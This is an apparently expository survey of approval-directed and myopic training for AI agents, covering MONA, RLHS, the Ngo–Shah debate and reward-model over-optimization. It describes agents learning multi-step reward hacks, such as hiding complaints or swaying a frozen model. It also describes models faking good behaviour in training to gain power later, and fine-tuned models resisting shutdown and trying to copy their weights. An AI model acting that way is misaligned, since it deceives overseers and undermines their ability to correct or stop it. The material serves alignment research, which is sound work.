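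The agent gains from this. If $p$ is the chance that the frozen model makes the decision that earns 1 rather than −1, the approval for a summary is

$$r^A = p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$$

For a Welsh applicant, that decision is always to accept. If the frozen model has a 60% chance of accepting after a neutral summary and a 90% chance after a warmer one, the warmer summary raises the approval from 0.2 to 0.8. For an English applicant, a colder summary has the same effect.

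The agent gets this extra 0.6 for the summary itself, within the single step that MONA optimises. Cutting off later rewards doesn't help, because the present approval score already depends on the result of the later decision. Farquhar and colleagues' theorem allows for this, since it leaves the agent an incentive to control its present approval, which here depends on the frozen model's decision.

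Neutral summaries left plenty of room for improvement. Farquhar and colleagues found that when an untrained copy of Gemini read the successful MONA agent's summaries, it earned about half of the agent's reward of roughly 0.4. The copy was therefore right about 60% of the time.

The hack returned only because the agent could influence the frozen model and the reward counted biased decisions as correct. If the reward had depended only on the applicant's finances, the agent would have had reason to push the frozen model towards decisions that the finances supported. The experiment therefore shows that approval based on outcomes has the faults of the measure used to judge them, but not that looking at outcomes does harm when the measure is accurate. The experiment also used a language model to finish the task, and a person might be more or less easily swayed by a slanted summary.

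### Learning approval from labelled behaviour

Heath changed the approval in another way, by replacing the exact values in Camera Dropbox, the small grid where an agent can block a camera, with learned estimates. Two simple classifiers each looked at the time, the situation and the action. One estimated the probability of intended behaviour and the other the probability of hacking, and the approval was the difference:

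$$r^A = P(\text{intended}) - P(\text{hacked})$$

An action with a 30% chance of being part of intended behaviour and a 5% chance of being part of a hack would score 0.25. Heath trained the classifiers on 512 or 2,048 examples and tried two ways of calibrating them, so that events given a probability of 30% would happen about 30% of the time. The agents had horizons of one or four steps.

None of the agents trained with learned approval went back to frequent hacking. In the best run, with a one-step horizon and 512 examples, the agent never hacked but showed the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with exact approval. It usually failed to deliver a box. Its average true return was −0.363, not far above the −0.5 an agent gets for spending all 50 steps without delivering one.

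The lack of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Heath trained the agents for 768 to 3,072 steps, while the original experiments used about a million. The best run had 1,536 steps, enough for about 31 full-length episodes, and its agent could rarely deliver even one box. Blocking the camera and then delivering two boxes takes more skill. Heath notes that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, and that most of the results come from a single run.

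A better test would compare this agent with one trained by ordinary RL for the same 1,536 steps. If that agent didn't hack either, the experiment would provide no evidence that the approval prevented hacking. Heath's main comparison instead uses the original ordinary RL agents, which had about 650 times as much training. With longer training, learned approval might produce the intended behaviour, or the agent might find actions that the classifiers overrate.

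Training a classifier to recognise hacking also requires examples labelled as hacks, and longer training wouldn't remove that requirement. Such examples are easy to supply in Camera Dropbox, where everyone knows the trick, but MONA is meant for cases in which the overseer can't recognise the hack. In those cases, an overseer could still learn to predict useful behaviour but would have no examples for training the second classifier. Heath leaves the fourth and fifth constructions, which use simulated outcomes, for later work.

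### The case for rating after the result

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation) that overseers should see more of the results. They worry that a person who rates advice immediately has to predict how well it will turn out, and that the AI giving the advice can influence that prediction. Training then rewards the AI for making people too optimistic.

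In the main test, a shopping assistant helped a simulated customer choose between three products, such as televisions. The assistant could see each product's features, but the customer had to ask about them. Buying nothing had a true utility of 0, and buying a product that didn't meet the customer's requirement had a utility of −1. For a suitable product, the utility was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. A customer who paid $1,250 when the cheapest suitable television was $1,000 would get 0.8.

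With ordinary RLHF, the evaluator compared conversations as soon as they ended. With RLHS, a language model first simulated what happened after the customer's decision, such as whether the television had the required resolution, and the evaluator took the simulated outcome into account. Llama-3.1-70B acted as both simulator and evaluator. Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 comparisons for each type of advice and used them to train smaller models as assistants.

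The difference between the methods lies in whose beliefs determine the expected utility:

$$\text{foresight: } \mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}\big[U\big] \qquad\qquad \text{hindsight: } \mathbb{E}_{s\sim P^W}\big[U\big]$$

Here $s$ is the true state of the world, including the television's features, and $U$ is the customer's expected utility from that state. On the left, $b$ is the evaluator's belief about that state, which depends on $z$, the evaluator's state of mind after the conversation. On the right, $P^W$ is the simulator's belief. If the simulator doesn't see the conversation, the assistant can't change $P^W$ by making false claims. It can still influence what the customer buys, but it no longer gains by misleading the customer into a bad purchase.

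In one set of runs, assistants trained on immediate ratings received almost the highest possible satisfaction scores, but their customers' average utility was −0.71. Since no outcome is worse than −1, at least 71% of customers must have bought something unsuitable. When the assistants were trained on simulated hindsight instead, average utility was 0.18. It was still 0.12 when Liang and colleagues replaced the large simulator with the assistant's own, weaker model. This supports their argument that a simulator can make mistakes and still be useful, provided the assistant's answers don't influence those mistakes.

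They then had 200 people use the finished assistants, half with each kind. Participants rated the service after deciding what to buy and again after buyers learned whether the product met their requirement. Buyers could also return the product, and a return counted as regret.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
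| Rating after learning the result, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People could hardly tell the two assistants apart before they learned the result. This is good evidence that immediate approval can miss a serious fault, even in a simple task. But the training used simulated evaluators, so the study shows that people preferred the resulting assistant, not that human ratings would have trained it equally well. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that simple simulations may not be enough for longer processes with many stages.

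### Which mistakes each method catches

Farquhar and colleagues reply that hindsight addresses sycophancy, a single-step hack, while they are concerned about the multi-step hacks that hindsight can encourage. They cite the frozen-model experiment as an example. For future systems with superhuman abilities, they think it will be safer to keep basing approval on foresight and to deal with single-step hacks in other ways, such as giving the overseer AI assistance.

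The two methods fail in opposite cases. Suppose a shopping assistant falsely claims that a television has 8K resolution. The customer is pleased with the answer at first but annoyed once the television arrives, so a rating given then penalizes the lie. MONA doesn't help, because the hack is a single false answer. When the email assistant hides complaints in a folder, Hugh sees little value in the folder at first but is pleased by the empty counter that evening. Rating with foresight gives the agent no reason to create the folder, while rating with hindsight rewards it for doing so.

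But hindsight would work in the email case too if Hugh looked far enough ahead and saw customers complaining again a month later. Liang and colleagues prove a result along these lines. If an evaluator sees $N$ steps of the outcome, the error from leaving out everything later is at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r-\underline r)}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\bar r$ and $\underline r$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards for one step. With $\gamma$ below 1, the limit shrinks towards zero as $N$ grows. However, the proof assumes that the evaluator judges each observed step by the person's true preferences. It doesn't cover an agent that has made a bad outcome look good, and a longer look doesn't help if the agent can keep up the appearance indefinitely.

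The frozen-model experiment is therefore only a partial answer to RLHS. In the loan task, the reward did not correctly measure which decisions were good, whereas in the shopping task, the simulator revealed a fact about the product that could be compared with the customer's known requirement. Hindsight is the stronger method when the outcome is that easy to check, but the case for MONA is better when an agent might be able to corrupt the check. Neither group tested both methods on the same task.

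An overseer can also catch the false claim about the television without rating the outcome, by checking the resolution on the specification sheet before approving the answer. Farquhar and colleagues have this kind of help in mind for single-step hacks. It wouldn't be enough for advice on which course to take, because the student may discover only months later that the teaching was poor. The overseer would then have to choose between relying on an uncertain forecast and waiting for a result that the agent may have had time to influence.

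## Whether short-sighted training prevents long-run goals

Even if Hugh rates every action before anyone knows how it turned out, and training never credits an action for later events, the resulting agent might still care about what happens later. Christiano raised a version of this worry in the 2014 essay on Arbital. To predict how Hugh would rate a refund, Arthur has to decide which records to look up and which calculations to run, and it may choose the ones that would most improve its prediction. It would then be pursuing a goal internally while choosing its outward actions by approval.

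Christiano answered that Arthur can also use approval to choose its calculations. If Hugh's judgements are coherent, steps that he rates highly add up to behaviour he would approve of, just as steps that each serve a goal add up to behaviour that serves the goal.

That may be too hard to build, so *Abstract approval-direction*, the follow-up on Arbital, also considers a cruder rule, under which Arthur makes every internal decision to raise the predicted rating of its final action. Arthur's internals then look much like a goal-directed agent's, but Christiano still expected little harm. To do harm, a flaw in Arthur's reasoning would have to cause irreversible trouble while Arthur was working out a single action, because a bad action would get a low rating. Christiano's best counterexample was extortion, in which someone threatens the part of Arthur that manages its memory into forgetting a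 critical fact. He also suggested counting anything Arthur does along the way that might affect the outside world as part of the rated action.

These answers assume that someone designs Arthur's internals. Christiano conceded that they don't work for a black-box search, which tries out many agents and keeps those that behave best. The designers would have little control over how the winning agent thinks, and an agent that got high ratings in tests might not seek approval elsewhere. Evolution similarly selected people for reproduction, but people don't reliably try to maximise it. In 2014 Christiano thought such a search was unlikely to produce a whole agent, and pointed out that it would be just as worrying for goal-directed designs. Developers now make language models by adjusting billions of numbers in a network until its outputs score well. This is more directed than trying agents at random,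 but much closer to a black-box search than to a program built from approved steps.

### Horizon, thinking and effects

"Myopic" can describe an agent's training, its thinking or its effects. Designers can set the training horizon, at least in principle. An agent's thinking is myopic if it doesn't choose actions based on their long-run results. Its actions can still have long-run effects, however it was trained and however it thinks.

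Myopic cognition has no agreed definition. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* describes one form, value myopia, in which an agent places no value on future states or rewards. Such an agent may still think about the future. To predict a strong chess player's next move, for example, a language model probably has to work out how the opponent would respond several moves later. In a related way, the people in Byrnes's example who take pride in their honesty may plan years ahead, but they aren't being honest as a way to win approval later.

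Training on a short horizon doesn't guarantee short-sighted goals either. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training in order to gain power later. In one example, developers train an agent to collect as many gold coins as it can in ten minutes. An agent that wants coins only during those ten minutes and one that wants coins for all time might collect equally many, in which case training wouldn't favour the first.

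### Turning approval into reward

Richard Ngo, a researcher in AI alignment, argued in 2020 that myopic training has no clear safety benefit and a large cost in performance. Part of the case is mathematical. Let $M(s,a)$ be the approval for action $a$ in situation $s$, and let $s'$ be the situation that follows. An ordinary long-horizon learner will behave in the same way as a myopic learner trained on $M$ if its reward is

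$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

The subtracted term is the highest score available at the next step, and it is zero after the last step. The email assistant's scores from the MONA example provide a small check, with $\gamma = 1$:

| First action | Score $M$ at step 1 | Best score at step 2 | Converted reward at step 1 | Total over both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort by urgency | 3 | 4 | 3 − 4 = −1 | −1 + 4 = 3 |
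| Create the folder | 1 | 10 | 1 − 10 = −9 | −9 + 10 = 1 |

The totals equal the original scores for the first step, so a learner that adds up rewards now sorts the complaints. This works for any number of steps because most of the terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t R_t = M(s_0,a_0) + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^t\Big[M(s_t,a_t) - \max_{a} M(s_t,a)\Big]$$

Each bracket is zero if the agent takes the highest-rated action at that step and negative otherwise. The best total an agent can get after its first action is therefore that action's approval.

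Ngo also argues in the other direction. If the overseer knows the correct long-run reward and gives each action a rating equal to the future reward it makes possible, a myopic agent has to estimate the same quantity as an ordinary one, and both may plan far ahead to do it. If Hugh rates each step of a year-long project by how much it will help, an agent that predicts his ratings well has probably thought about the whole year.

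This is a good reason not to expect myopic cognition from myopic training, but it doesn't make the two kinds of training interchangeable in practice. In the email example, the converted reward for creating the folder is −9, which nobody would have thought to write down. Without the conversion, the ordinary learner would create the folder, as it did before. Rohin Shah, later the senior author of the MONA paper, also saw no reason to convert approval into reward. With approval, the agent already has a rating of how good each action is, while with the converted reward it has to work that out again from a series of results.

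Alex Turner added that the equivalence does not show that approval is dangerous. Even an agent that acts at random maximises some reward function, and that is no reason to expect it to seek power. The danger depends on which reward functions people would actually use.

The equivalence also fails if the agent can interfere with its training, as Ngo acknowledged. If an agent could overwrite its reward at some later step, a long-horizon learner would have reason to steer towards that step, but a myopic one would not systematically seek it out. Ngo gave this little weight because an agent is unlikely to discover such tampering by accident. An agent that tampered on purpose would already have the intentions designers want to prevent.

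### The price of judging now

Suppose the agent emails a customer and Hugh can't tell whether the message was a good idea. With ordinary RL, he can give it a reward of 0, wait for the reply and reward the agent then. With myopic training, he has to predict the reply. Ngo argued that an overseer must therefore understand in advance every strategy the agent is supposed to learn, while in ordinary RL the overseer only has to recognise a good result.

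Ngo's example was AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. The developers could reward it for winning, which a simple program can check. Ngo thought AlphaGo would have taken years or decades longer to develop if they had first needed to understand the advantages of each move.

Such an overseer might have prevented Move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the champion Lee Sedol, in March 2016. Some commentators thought the move was a mistake, and AlphaGo's model of human play put the chance that a person would choose it at about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo went on to win the game. Suppose a professional overseer would have rated Move 37 at 0.2 and a conventional move at 0.7. An approval-directed AlphaGo would have played the conventional move, even if it had calculated that Move 37 was more likely to win.

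A better-equipped overseer could have approved the move. Experts came to admire it after studying it, and AlphaGo's own estimates could have helped a professional see its value. But AlphaGo had learned those estimates from the results of millions of finished games, so the overseer would still have relied on knowledge that came from outcomes.

Go is an especially favourable example for Ngo, because the rules define winning exactly and the program can't win by deceiving the referee. Shah agreed that approval is a significant handicap when people can specify the reward correctly. Ngo accepted that nobody can wait for the results of plans that take decades, so feedback on them has to include predictions. He also said that myopic training would look more competitive if RL turned out to be bad at assigning credit over long periods.

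### Small mistakes in approval and reward

Shah's main argument for myopic training was that small errors in approval are less likely than small errors in reward to encourage a catastrophe. An agent that gets a point for every berry it collects can usually collect more if it has more resources and nobody can switch it off. Many other simple rewards also create an incentive to gain power, but approval usually does not unless the overseer approves of gaining power. Shah also argued that a person rating each action would not have approved when an RL agent in a boat-racing game went around in circles to collect points.

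Ngo replied that an overseer who approves of whatever seems likely to produce more berries will also approve of gaining power, if gaining power produces berries. The overseer could object to the power-seeking, but a designer who noticed it could just as well add a penalty to the reward. Turner thought a dangerous plan was still less likely under approval, because many nearly independent judgements would have to favour it. Ngo answered that the judgements aren't independent if the overseer asks the same question about berries every time.

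The penalty is harder to get right than the disapproval, though, because Hugh has to rate the folder much lower to stop an ordinary agent than to stop a myopic one. This supports Shah's claim about small errors, provided the overseer at least vaguely senses that the action is wrong.

They also disagreed about how people judge actions. Shah thought that people mostly follow habits and rules of thumb, and usually predict consequences only in unfamiliar situations. For example, most people reject killing one person to provide organs for five others, and Shah doubted that they do so by comparing outcomes. Ngo accepted that approval comes naturally when the overseer already knows what the agent should do. But for a new strategy, he expected the overseer to predict the results and judge them, and in that case he saw little reason not to look at the actual results instead.

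Shah's answer depended on using amplification or debate to keep the overseer more capable than the agent. The agent could then surpass people without surpassing its overseer, and would still be useful because it is much faster. Shah conceded that if the agent became more capable than its overseer, myopic training would probably be little or no better than ordinary RL at producing the right behaviour.

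Ngo saw a further problem with an overseer capable enough to judge long plans. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with propaganda for AI. To rate the first paragraph, the overseer predicts the rest of the book. The predicted propaganda influences the overseer, who rates the first paragraph more highly as a result. A vaguer prediction might avoid this, but Ngo doubted that it would be good enough for other tasks. For instance, an overseer rating the early steps of building a rocket may need to foresee which nuts and bolts the rocket will require.

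For this to happen, the overseer must predict the propaganda well enough to be persuaded by it without recognising it as propaganda. This failure is possible, but it requires more than good foresight. Hubinger pointed out that the argument doesn't apply to an agent that imitates its overseer, because nobody rates the consequences of the agent's actions. Ngo agreed, but didn't expect imitation to compete with other methods.

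### Semi-myopia

Shah suggested that an overseer could recover some of the lost performance by watching a whole attempt before rating each action in it. Ngo called this semi-myopia.

Ngo thought semi-myopia was worth exploring, but objected to using it to defend myopic training in general. An overseer who is impressed by a result for the wrong reasons may rate every action that led to it highly, as Hugh does with the folder once he has seen the empty counter. Shah agreed that an overseer worried about manipulation over a certain number of steps should give the ratings before the agent has taken that many steps.

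Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, concluded from the exchange that the formal horizon was a poor way to define myopic training, because a far-sighted system can supply the ratings for a short-sighted learner. He suggested defining it instead as training in which small errors in the feedback are unlikely to cause huge errors in the outcome. This would make Shah's main claim a condition that a training method must meet to count as myopic.

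By the end of their discussion, Ngo and Shah agreed that myopic training need not produce myopic cognition, and Shah didn't consider myopic cognition a major reason to use myopic training. The MONA experiments later supported Shah's view that the horizon can matter. Farquhar and colleagues gave short-horizon and long-horizon agents the same feedback, and only the long-horizon agents learned multi-step hacks. But the approval in those experiments didn't reward the hacks, so the results don't address Ngo's argument about an overseer whose foresight leads them to reward such hacks.

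### Learners that cooperate with their future selves

Setting the discount to zero doesn't always make a learner ignore the future. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own past self. The reward depends on its present move and its previous one:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
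|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the present round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates therefore averages 0, while one that always defects averages −0.5. A learner with $\gamma = 0$ should still defect, because only the present reward counts.

REINFORCE, a standard RL algorithm, nearly always learned to defect. Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of each action's reward, cooperated about 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, even though its discount factor was also zero.

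The learner couldn't see its previous move but tended to repeat it. When it defected for several rounds, it mostly earned −0.5, which lowered its estimated reward for defecting. When it cooperated for several rounds, it mostly earned 0. An occasional random defection then earned 0.5 and raised the estimate for defecting, but a new run of defections soon lowered it again. The two estimates stayed close together, and the learner kept returning to cooperation without needing to plan or have goals about the future.

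Adding another layer of selection can have a similar effect. In population-based training, many learners run in parallel, and copies of the best performers regularly replace the worst. Krueger and colleagues found that this often led to cooperation, especially with large populations and frequent replacement, even though each learner's own training was myopic. A learner that had cooperated in the previous round was more likely to score well and be copied.

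The researchers tried to remove the incentive by moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's cooperation benefited the next learner to arrive. This reduced cooperation to nearly the normal level in most of the simple tests, though it still reached 20% in some small populations. The method did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training improved accuracy faster but also changed users' interests faster and further. The simulation shows that changing the training procedure can increase such effects even when the measure of success stays the same. It doesn't measure how much real recommenders change people, because the effect of recommendations on users was built into it.

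Carlsmith therefore distinguishes two meanings of "episode", the unit of activity used in training. The intuitive episode is whatever unit designers find natural, such as one game or one conversation. The incentivized episode is the period over which training directly pressures the agent to care about consequences. For a language model, the incentivized episode is longer than the prediction of one token (a word or piece of a word), though that might look like a complete episode. This is because the usual architecture also gives the model an incentive during training to do work that helps it predict later tokens.

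### The button that costs a later agent

Even an agent that really cares only about its present reward might sometimes give it up. Hubinger and a co-author, in *Open Problems in Myopia*, imagine a button that gives an agent 1 point now and takes 10 from the agent in the next episode. A myopic agent should press it. They use refraining as a simple model of deception, since a deceptive agent also gives up something now for a later benefit, such as avoiding a change to its goals. They give several reasons why a myopic agent might refrain:

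- The agent may expect agents in other episodes to reason as it does. If they all press, each gains 1 and loses 10 because of its predecessor, for a total of −9. If they all refrain, each gets 0. The agent may therefore treat its own decision as evidence about what its predecessor did.
- The agent may not know which episode it is in. Suppose pressing the button costs 10 points to every agent after episode 1,000, and there is a probability $p$ that the present agent is one of them. Pressing is then worth $1 - 10p$, which is negative if $p$ is above 10%.
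- The agent may think that an earlier agent is simulating it to decide whether it should exist. It might then give up a point to benefit the earlier agent, in the hope of making its own existence more likely.

A short-sighted goal can also be bad in itself. An agent that wants only to avoid pressing the button in the present episode is perfectly myopic, but never presses it. More generally, any sequence of actions fits some myopic goal, so knowing that an agent is myopic doesn't show that it is safe. Hubinger and a co-author thought such goals were unlikely to matter much in practice.

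These are thought experiments, and some depend on unusual reasoning about copies and simulations. But the first closely resembles what Krueger and colleagues found. Population-based training favoured learners whose present cooperation was correlated with their past cooperation, and no learner had to reason about the correlation. Hubinger and the co-author suggest looking for a deliberately limited decision theory that would ignore such considerations. The agent would also have to keep that theory, although ordinary causal reasoning might lead it to adopt a better one.

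### What goals a language model takes from short tasks

Carlsmith gives reasons for and against expecting short training episodes to produce long-run goals. Goals don't naturally come with time limits, so a model trained on mathematics problems for five minutes at a time might want the problems solved even after the five minutes are over. It might also measure time in words or computing steps, which don't correspond neatly to hours and days. On the other hand, training penalises a long-run goal whenever it interferes with the task. A model that spent its five minutes writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem within a century would get a low reward.

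Developers can create such conflicts deliberately. They could offer the coin-collecting agent more coins later if it gives up some now, and penalise it for accepting. Carlsmith expects this to work best before the agent understands that it is in training. Once it understands this, an agent with a long-run goal might refuse the offer so that training doesn't change the goal.

A long-run goal could also appear after training. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* considers systems that seek things such as reward or deployment. Such a system might acquire a more ambitious goal by chance or while working on an especially ambitious task. If seeking reward no longer made sense in deployment, the system might also start to reflect on its aims, and the results would be unpredictable. An ambitious goal might need to arise only once if the system could pass it on, for instance through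 memory that persists between tasks.

In one experiment, training on single replies changed how a model responded to the prospect of being shut down. Taylor, Chua and colleagues trained models on 1,073 short conversations (*Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs*, 2025). In each, a user set a task and explained how they would score the answer, and the assistant gave a poor answer that scored well. The tasks were low-stakes, such as writing a poem or a simple function, and the researchers filtered out harmful answers.

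The trained models exploited scoring methods they hadn't seen before. One tried to cheat in 94% of chess games, and cheating required a plan of several steps. GPT-4.1 also resisted shutdown more often than before the training, sometimes by trying to copy its own weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Training only on the coding tasks did not produce this wider misbehaviour.

None of the training conversations lasted long enough for an assistant to benefit from avoiding shutdown, so the resistance to shutdown probably came from associations the model had already learned rather than a reward for surviving. This is evidence that training on short examples doesn't keep a model's behaviour short-sighted. It is much weaker evidence about myopic RL, because Taylor, Chua and colleagues trained the models to imitate examples and didn't compare different horizons. Resisting shutdown in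 a test also doesn't show that a model has a lasting goal.

A more direct test would be to have language models play the prisoner's dilemma against their past selves. *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, by one of the researchers who designed the original test, proposes this but reports no results. Researchers could explain the game in a prompt, though the answer might then depend heavily on the wording. They could instead fine-tune the model on the game with myopic RL, and persistent cooperation would then be more worrying. Even then, a model might cooperate because it was imitating far-sighted people from its training text. The original paper is probably in its training data, so the model might also recognise the test and defect to hide a long-run goal.

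## What happens when the predictor is wrong

An approval-directed agent acts on predicted ratings, so it can do harm even if its overseer would have rated every action correctly. The agent takes the action with the highest predicted rating, and an action is more likely to come first if the predictor has overrated it. The chosen action therefore tends to be overrated, even if the predictor overrates actions as often as it underrates them. Researchers call this the optimizer's curse.

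### Picking the best-looking action

Suppose the true ratings of the available actions follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The predictor adds an independent error to each rating, drawn from the same distribution, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction.

| Actions compared | Predicted rating of the chosen action | Its true rating | True rating of the best action available |
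|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

On average, the chosen action is worth half its prediction. True ratings and errors vary equally, so each contributes half of an unusually high prediction. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. If $X$ is the true rating, $Z$ is an independent error, both are normal, and $\hat X = X + Z$ is the prediction, then

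$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat X = \hat x] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(\hat x - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

The last fraction is one half here, and it would be 0.8 if the errors were half as large. Searching more widely still helps in this example, because the action with the highest predicted rating among 10,000 is better than the one with the highest among 100. But the amount by which the predicted rating exceeds the actual one also grows, from 1.8 to 2.7.

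Arthur can remove the disappointment by halving every prediction. It then predicts a rating of 1.8 for the best-looking of 100 actions, and that action gets 1.8 on average. A predictor is calibrated if actions with a predicted rating of 0.6 receive 0.6 on average. Christiano's rule already requires calibration, because Arthur compares expected ratings, and a proper expectation accounts for possible error.

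Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove a general version. Let $R_i$ be the true reward of option $i$, $T$ the training data and $\hat r(i) = \mathbb{E}[R_i \mid T]$ the calibrated prediction. If the agent uses only these data to choose option $J$, and the set of options on offer gives no further clue about their rewards, then

$$\mathbb{E}[R_J] = \mathbb{E}[\hat r(J)]$$

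However hard the agent searches, it gets on average what it expected.

Calibration can also change which action the agent takes. Suppose the predictor predicts a rating of 2 for an ordinary reply, with an error variance of ¼, and 3 for a strange one, with an error variance of 4. By the rule above, the ordinary reply is worth 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 and the strange one 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, so Arthur sends the ordinary reply. Arthur can only make this correction if it knows how unreliable each prediction is.

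### Rare actions and extreme errors

Calibration is an average over some set of actions, usually familiar ones, so it provides little information about the predictor's accuracy on an action that rarely occurs in that set. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. The starting model produces the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. The true acceptability of the three outputs is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, respectively. The learned reward gives 60% of its weight to acceptability and 40% to an irrelevant feature, such as a confident tone.

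Suppose only the third output has this feature, so the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. On the starting model's outputs, reward and acceptability have a correlation of about 0.8, and anyone checking a sample would think the reward fairly good. Training then makes each output $z$ more or less likely according to its reward:

$$\pi(z) \propto \pi_0(z)\, e^{\,r(z)/\lambda}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model, and a smaller $\lambda$ means stronger optimization.

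| Strength of optimization | Chance of the third output | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.74 |
| $\lambda = 0.1$ | 9% | 0.82 |
| $\lambda = 0.02$ | 86% | 0.47 |
| Always take the highest reward | 100% | 0.40 |

Mild optimization helps because it mostly moves probability from the second output to the first. Strong optimization leads to the third. An agent that follows Christiano's rule literally corresponds to the bottom row of the table.

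Errors can also be rare but very large. A distribution has heavy tails if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers an agent that accepts only options whose predicted value exceeds a threshold. If the errors have light enough tails and are independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value rises without limit as the threshold rises. If the errors have much heavier tails than the true values, the expected true value instead approaches the average of all the options, which is what the agent would get by picking at random.

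If the errors in the example with 10,000 actions follow a heavy-tailed *t*-distribution with two degrees of freedom instead of a normal distribution, the best-looking action typically has a prediction of around 85 and a true rating of about 0.04. A correction that accounted for the heavy tails would reduce the 85 to almost zero, while one that assumed normal errors might only halve it, leaving an estimate above 40.

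Christiano's scale from 0 to 1 rules out a prediction of 85, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents this kind of failure. But the predictor can still mistakenly give a harmful action a 1, which is enough for the agent to choose it. A bounded scale also leaves little room to rate a disaster much lower than a nuisance, as in the example of the doubtful bridge.

### Over-optimizing a learned reward

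The reward model in RLHF is a kind of approval predictor, and researchers have measured what happens when a language model's answers are optimized for its scores. Gao and colleagues replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter model and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. They trained smaller models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict which of two answers the gold model would score higher. Then they optimized for the smaller models' scores, either by training language models with RL or by sampling $n$ answers and keeping the one with the highest predicted reward.

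They measured how far a model had moved from its starting point by the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities the two versions give to the same answers. For the best of $n$ answers it is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

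Here $\alpha$ sets the early gains, and $\beta$ sets how quickly errors overtake them. In the first formula, the gold reward peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Independent normal errors can't explain the eventual fall in true reward. With such errors, more predicted reward always brings more true reward, though less than the agent expects. Halving the predictions therefore would not have fixed these reward models. Gao and colleagues infer that the errors had some other distribution or that another kind of failure also contributed.

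Larger reward models and more training data gave better results, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A language model with 6 billion parameters did not over-optimize more than one with 1.2 billion. This is evidence against the assumption that a more capable agent always exploits its predictor more. However, both models went through the same training procedures, and neither result shows how an agent that reasons about its evaluator would behave.

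The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar curve for methods that train a language model directly on preferences, with GPT-4's choices as the gold standard.

An imperfect reward does not always make an agent's choices worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a predictor that adds the same constant to every rating is always wrong but still ranks the actions correctly. Errors matter when they favour particular behaviour. The paper describes a case where a changed prompt raised a system's score for explanation quality from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system had started copying the expected wording and was no more precise at identifying defects.

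Aouad and colleagues measured how much additional data helps. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the gold rewards, and predictors with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. For each predictor, the researchers sampled up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold reward it reached before over-optimization set in. This peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest predictor, that formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for proportional growth. The pattern largely persisted when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

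By this formula, getting 41% more improvement requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from a thousand to a million, so collecting more ratings from Hugh is a slow way to make a hard search safe. The gold standard in these experiments was itself a model, not a person, and people may make mistakes that collecting more of their ratings would not reveal.

### Limits on drift, and pooled predictors

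A common remedy is to limit how far training may move a model from its starting point, where the predictor's errors are better understood. Developers subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the reward or set a maximum. Aouad and colleagues calculate how large that maximum should be. If true rewards are normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average improvement over the starting model is at most

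$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the permitted divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons and $p$ the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit on drift should therefore grow with the logarithm of the data. A tighter limit wastes what the predictor has learned, and a looser one invites over-optimization.

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. At any given distance from the starting model, the penalty did not improve the gold reward. They caution that this result may depend on their settings.

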